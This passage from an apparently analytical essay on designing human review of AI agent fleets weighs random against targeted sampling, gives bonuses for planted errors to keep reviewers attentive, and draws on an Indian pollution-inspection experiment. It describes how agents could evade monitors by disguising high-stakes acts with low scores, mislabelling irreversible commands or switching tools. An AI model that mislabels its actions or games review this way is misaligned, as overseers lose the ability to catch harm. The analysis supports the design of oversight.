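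Splitting the budget between the two rules is a reasonable hedge. If half the reviews follow the equalised rule and half are uniform, a disguised high-stakes act has a 1.3% chance of review, and the expected harm before one is caught is about 7,800 units. However, the limit on undisguised harm rises from 191 units to about 450. The right split depends on how easily an agent could get a low score for a high-stakes act, which the operator can learn only by reviewing some low-scoring actions.

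Some inputs to a review rule are much harder for an agent to fake than others. The tool an agent called, the account it used, the destination of a transfer and the number of rows it deleted can come from system logs that the agent can't edit. Its task description, stated confidence and file names come from the agent. A stakes score built from system logs is therefore better suited to a public rule than most uncertainty scores are.

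Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that checking an easily faked input can be better than discarding it, which is what earlier work on strategic classification would suggest. If a lender audits enough applicants' stated assets to make lying unprofitable, it can keep using those figures and give honest applicants credit for them. For a fleet of agents, this means that reviewers should check the score as well as the action. If an agent labels a command as a reversible clean-up and the reviewer finds that it could not have been undone, the false label is itself a violation, even if the command did no damage. The argument depends on effective penalties, and that remains its weakest part when applied to an AI system.

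### Incentives for the reviewers

Human reviewers need a reason to look, just as Agarwal's auditor had to earn something from each catch. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies people who check an AI's output for an employer who can't observe their effort. Paying them only for accuracy stops motivating effort as the AI improves. In the fleet, someone who approved a random sample of actions without reading them would be right 99.58% of the time.

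They prove that, for payments that rise in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as one divided by the AI's error rate. More complicated payments based on accuracy can slow this growth but can't prevent it. Paying people for agreeing with each other doesn't solve the problem either, since people who approve everything will agree.

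Their solution is to plant tasks on which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. In the simplest version of their model, a reviewer who makes effort e catches an error with probability e, and finds that effort as costly as losing e²/2 in pay. If the operator rewarded only accuracy, getting reviewers to catch 80% of errors at the fleet's base rate would require paying about 190 for each correct decision. If 5% of the tasks are planted, a bonus of 16 for each one caught produces the same effort, and the average bonus is 0.64 per task. The required bonus stays the same as the agents improve, because the reward depends on the share of planted tasks rather than the share of real errors.

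The test cases discussed earlier can therefore motivate reviewers as well as measure them. Yin and colleagues assume that people respond rationally to pay, but a bonus can't do much about fatigue or missing information. They suggest planting either the AI's past mistakes, which look natural but are limited in number, or altered versions of its current output, which are easier to produce in large numbers but may look artificial.

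### Targeted inspections in Indian factories

The theory favours some randomness, but the best field evidence shows that purely random inspection can be weak. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants, and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. The plants improved their compliance only slightly, and the random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator's staff chose themselves.

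When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half got fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that these targeted inspections reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would, even though the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

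The likely reason is that an extra inspection carried too small an expected penalty to give moderate polluters much reason to change. In the working-paper version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) found that the costs of regulation fell mostly on extremely polluting plants, so an average random inspection cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one. This fits the deterrence condition, under which doubling a low detection probability has no effect if the result is still below g/(g + P).

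This is strong evidence against spending a whole budget on a uniform sample, at least where past behaviour predicts future harm. It is weaker evidence for a strict cut-off, because the experiment compared the regulator's choices only with uniform random ones. It didn't test a design that favours likely offenders but keeps a random element, such as the graded or equalised rule. A factory also has less room to adapt than an agent. Its owner can't easily hide that it is a large dye works, so the regulator's guess about which plants are dirty stays useful even after owners learn how it chooses. An agent can switch to another tool or a smaller transfer within seconds, so a guess based on last month's log may already be out of date.
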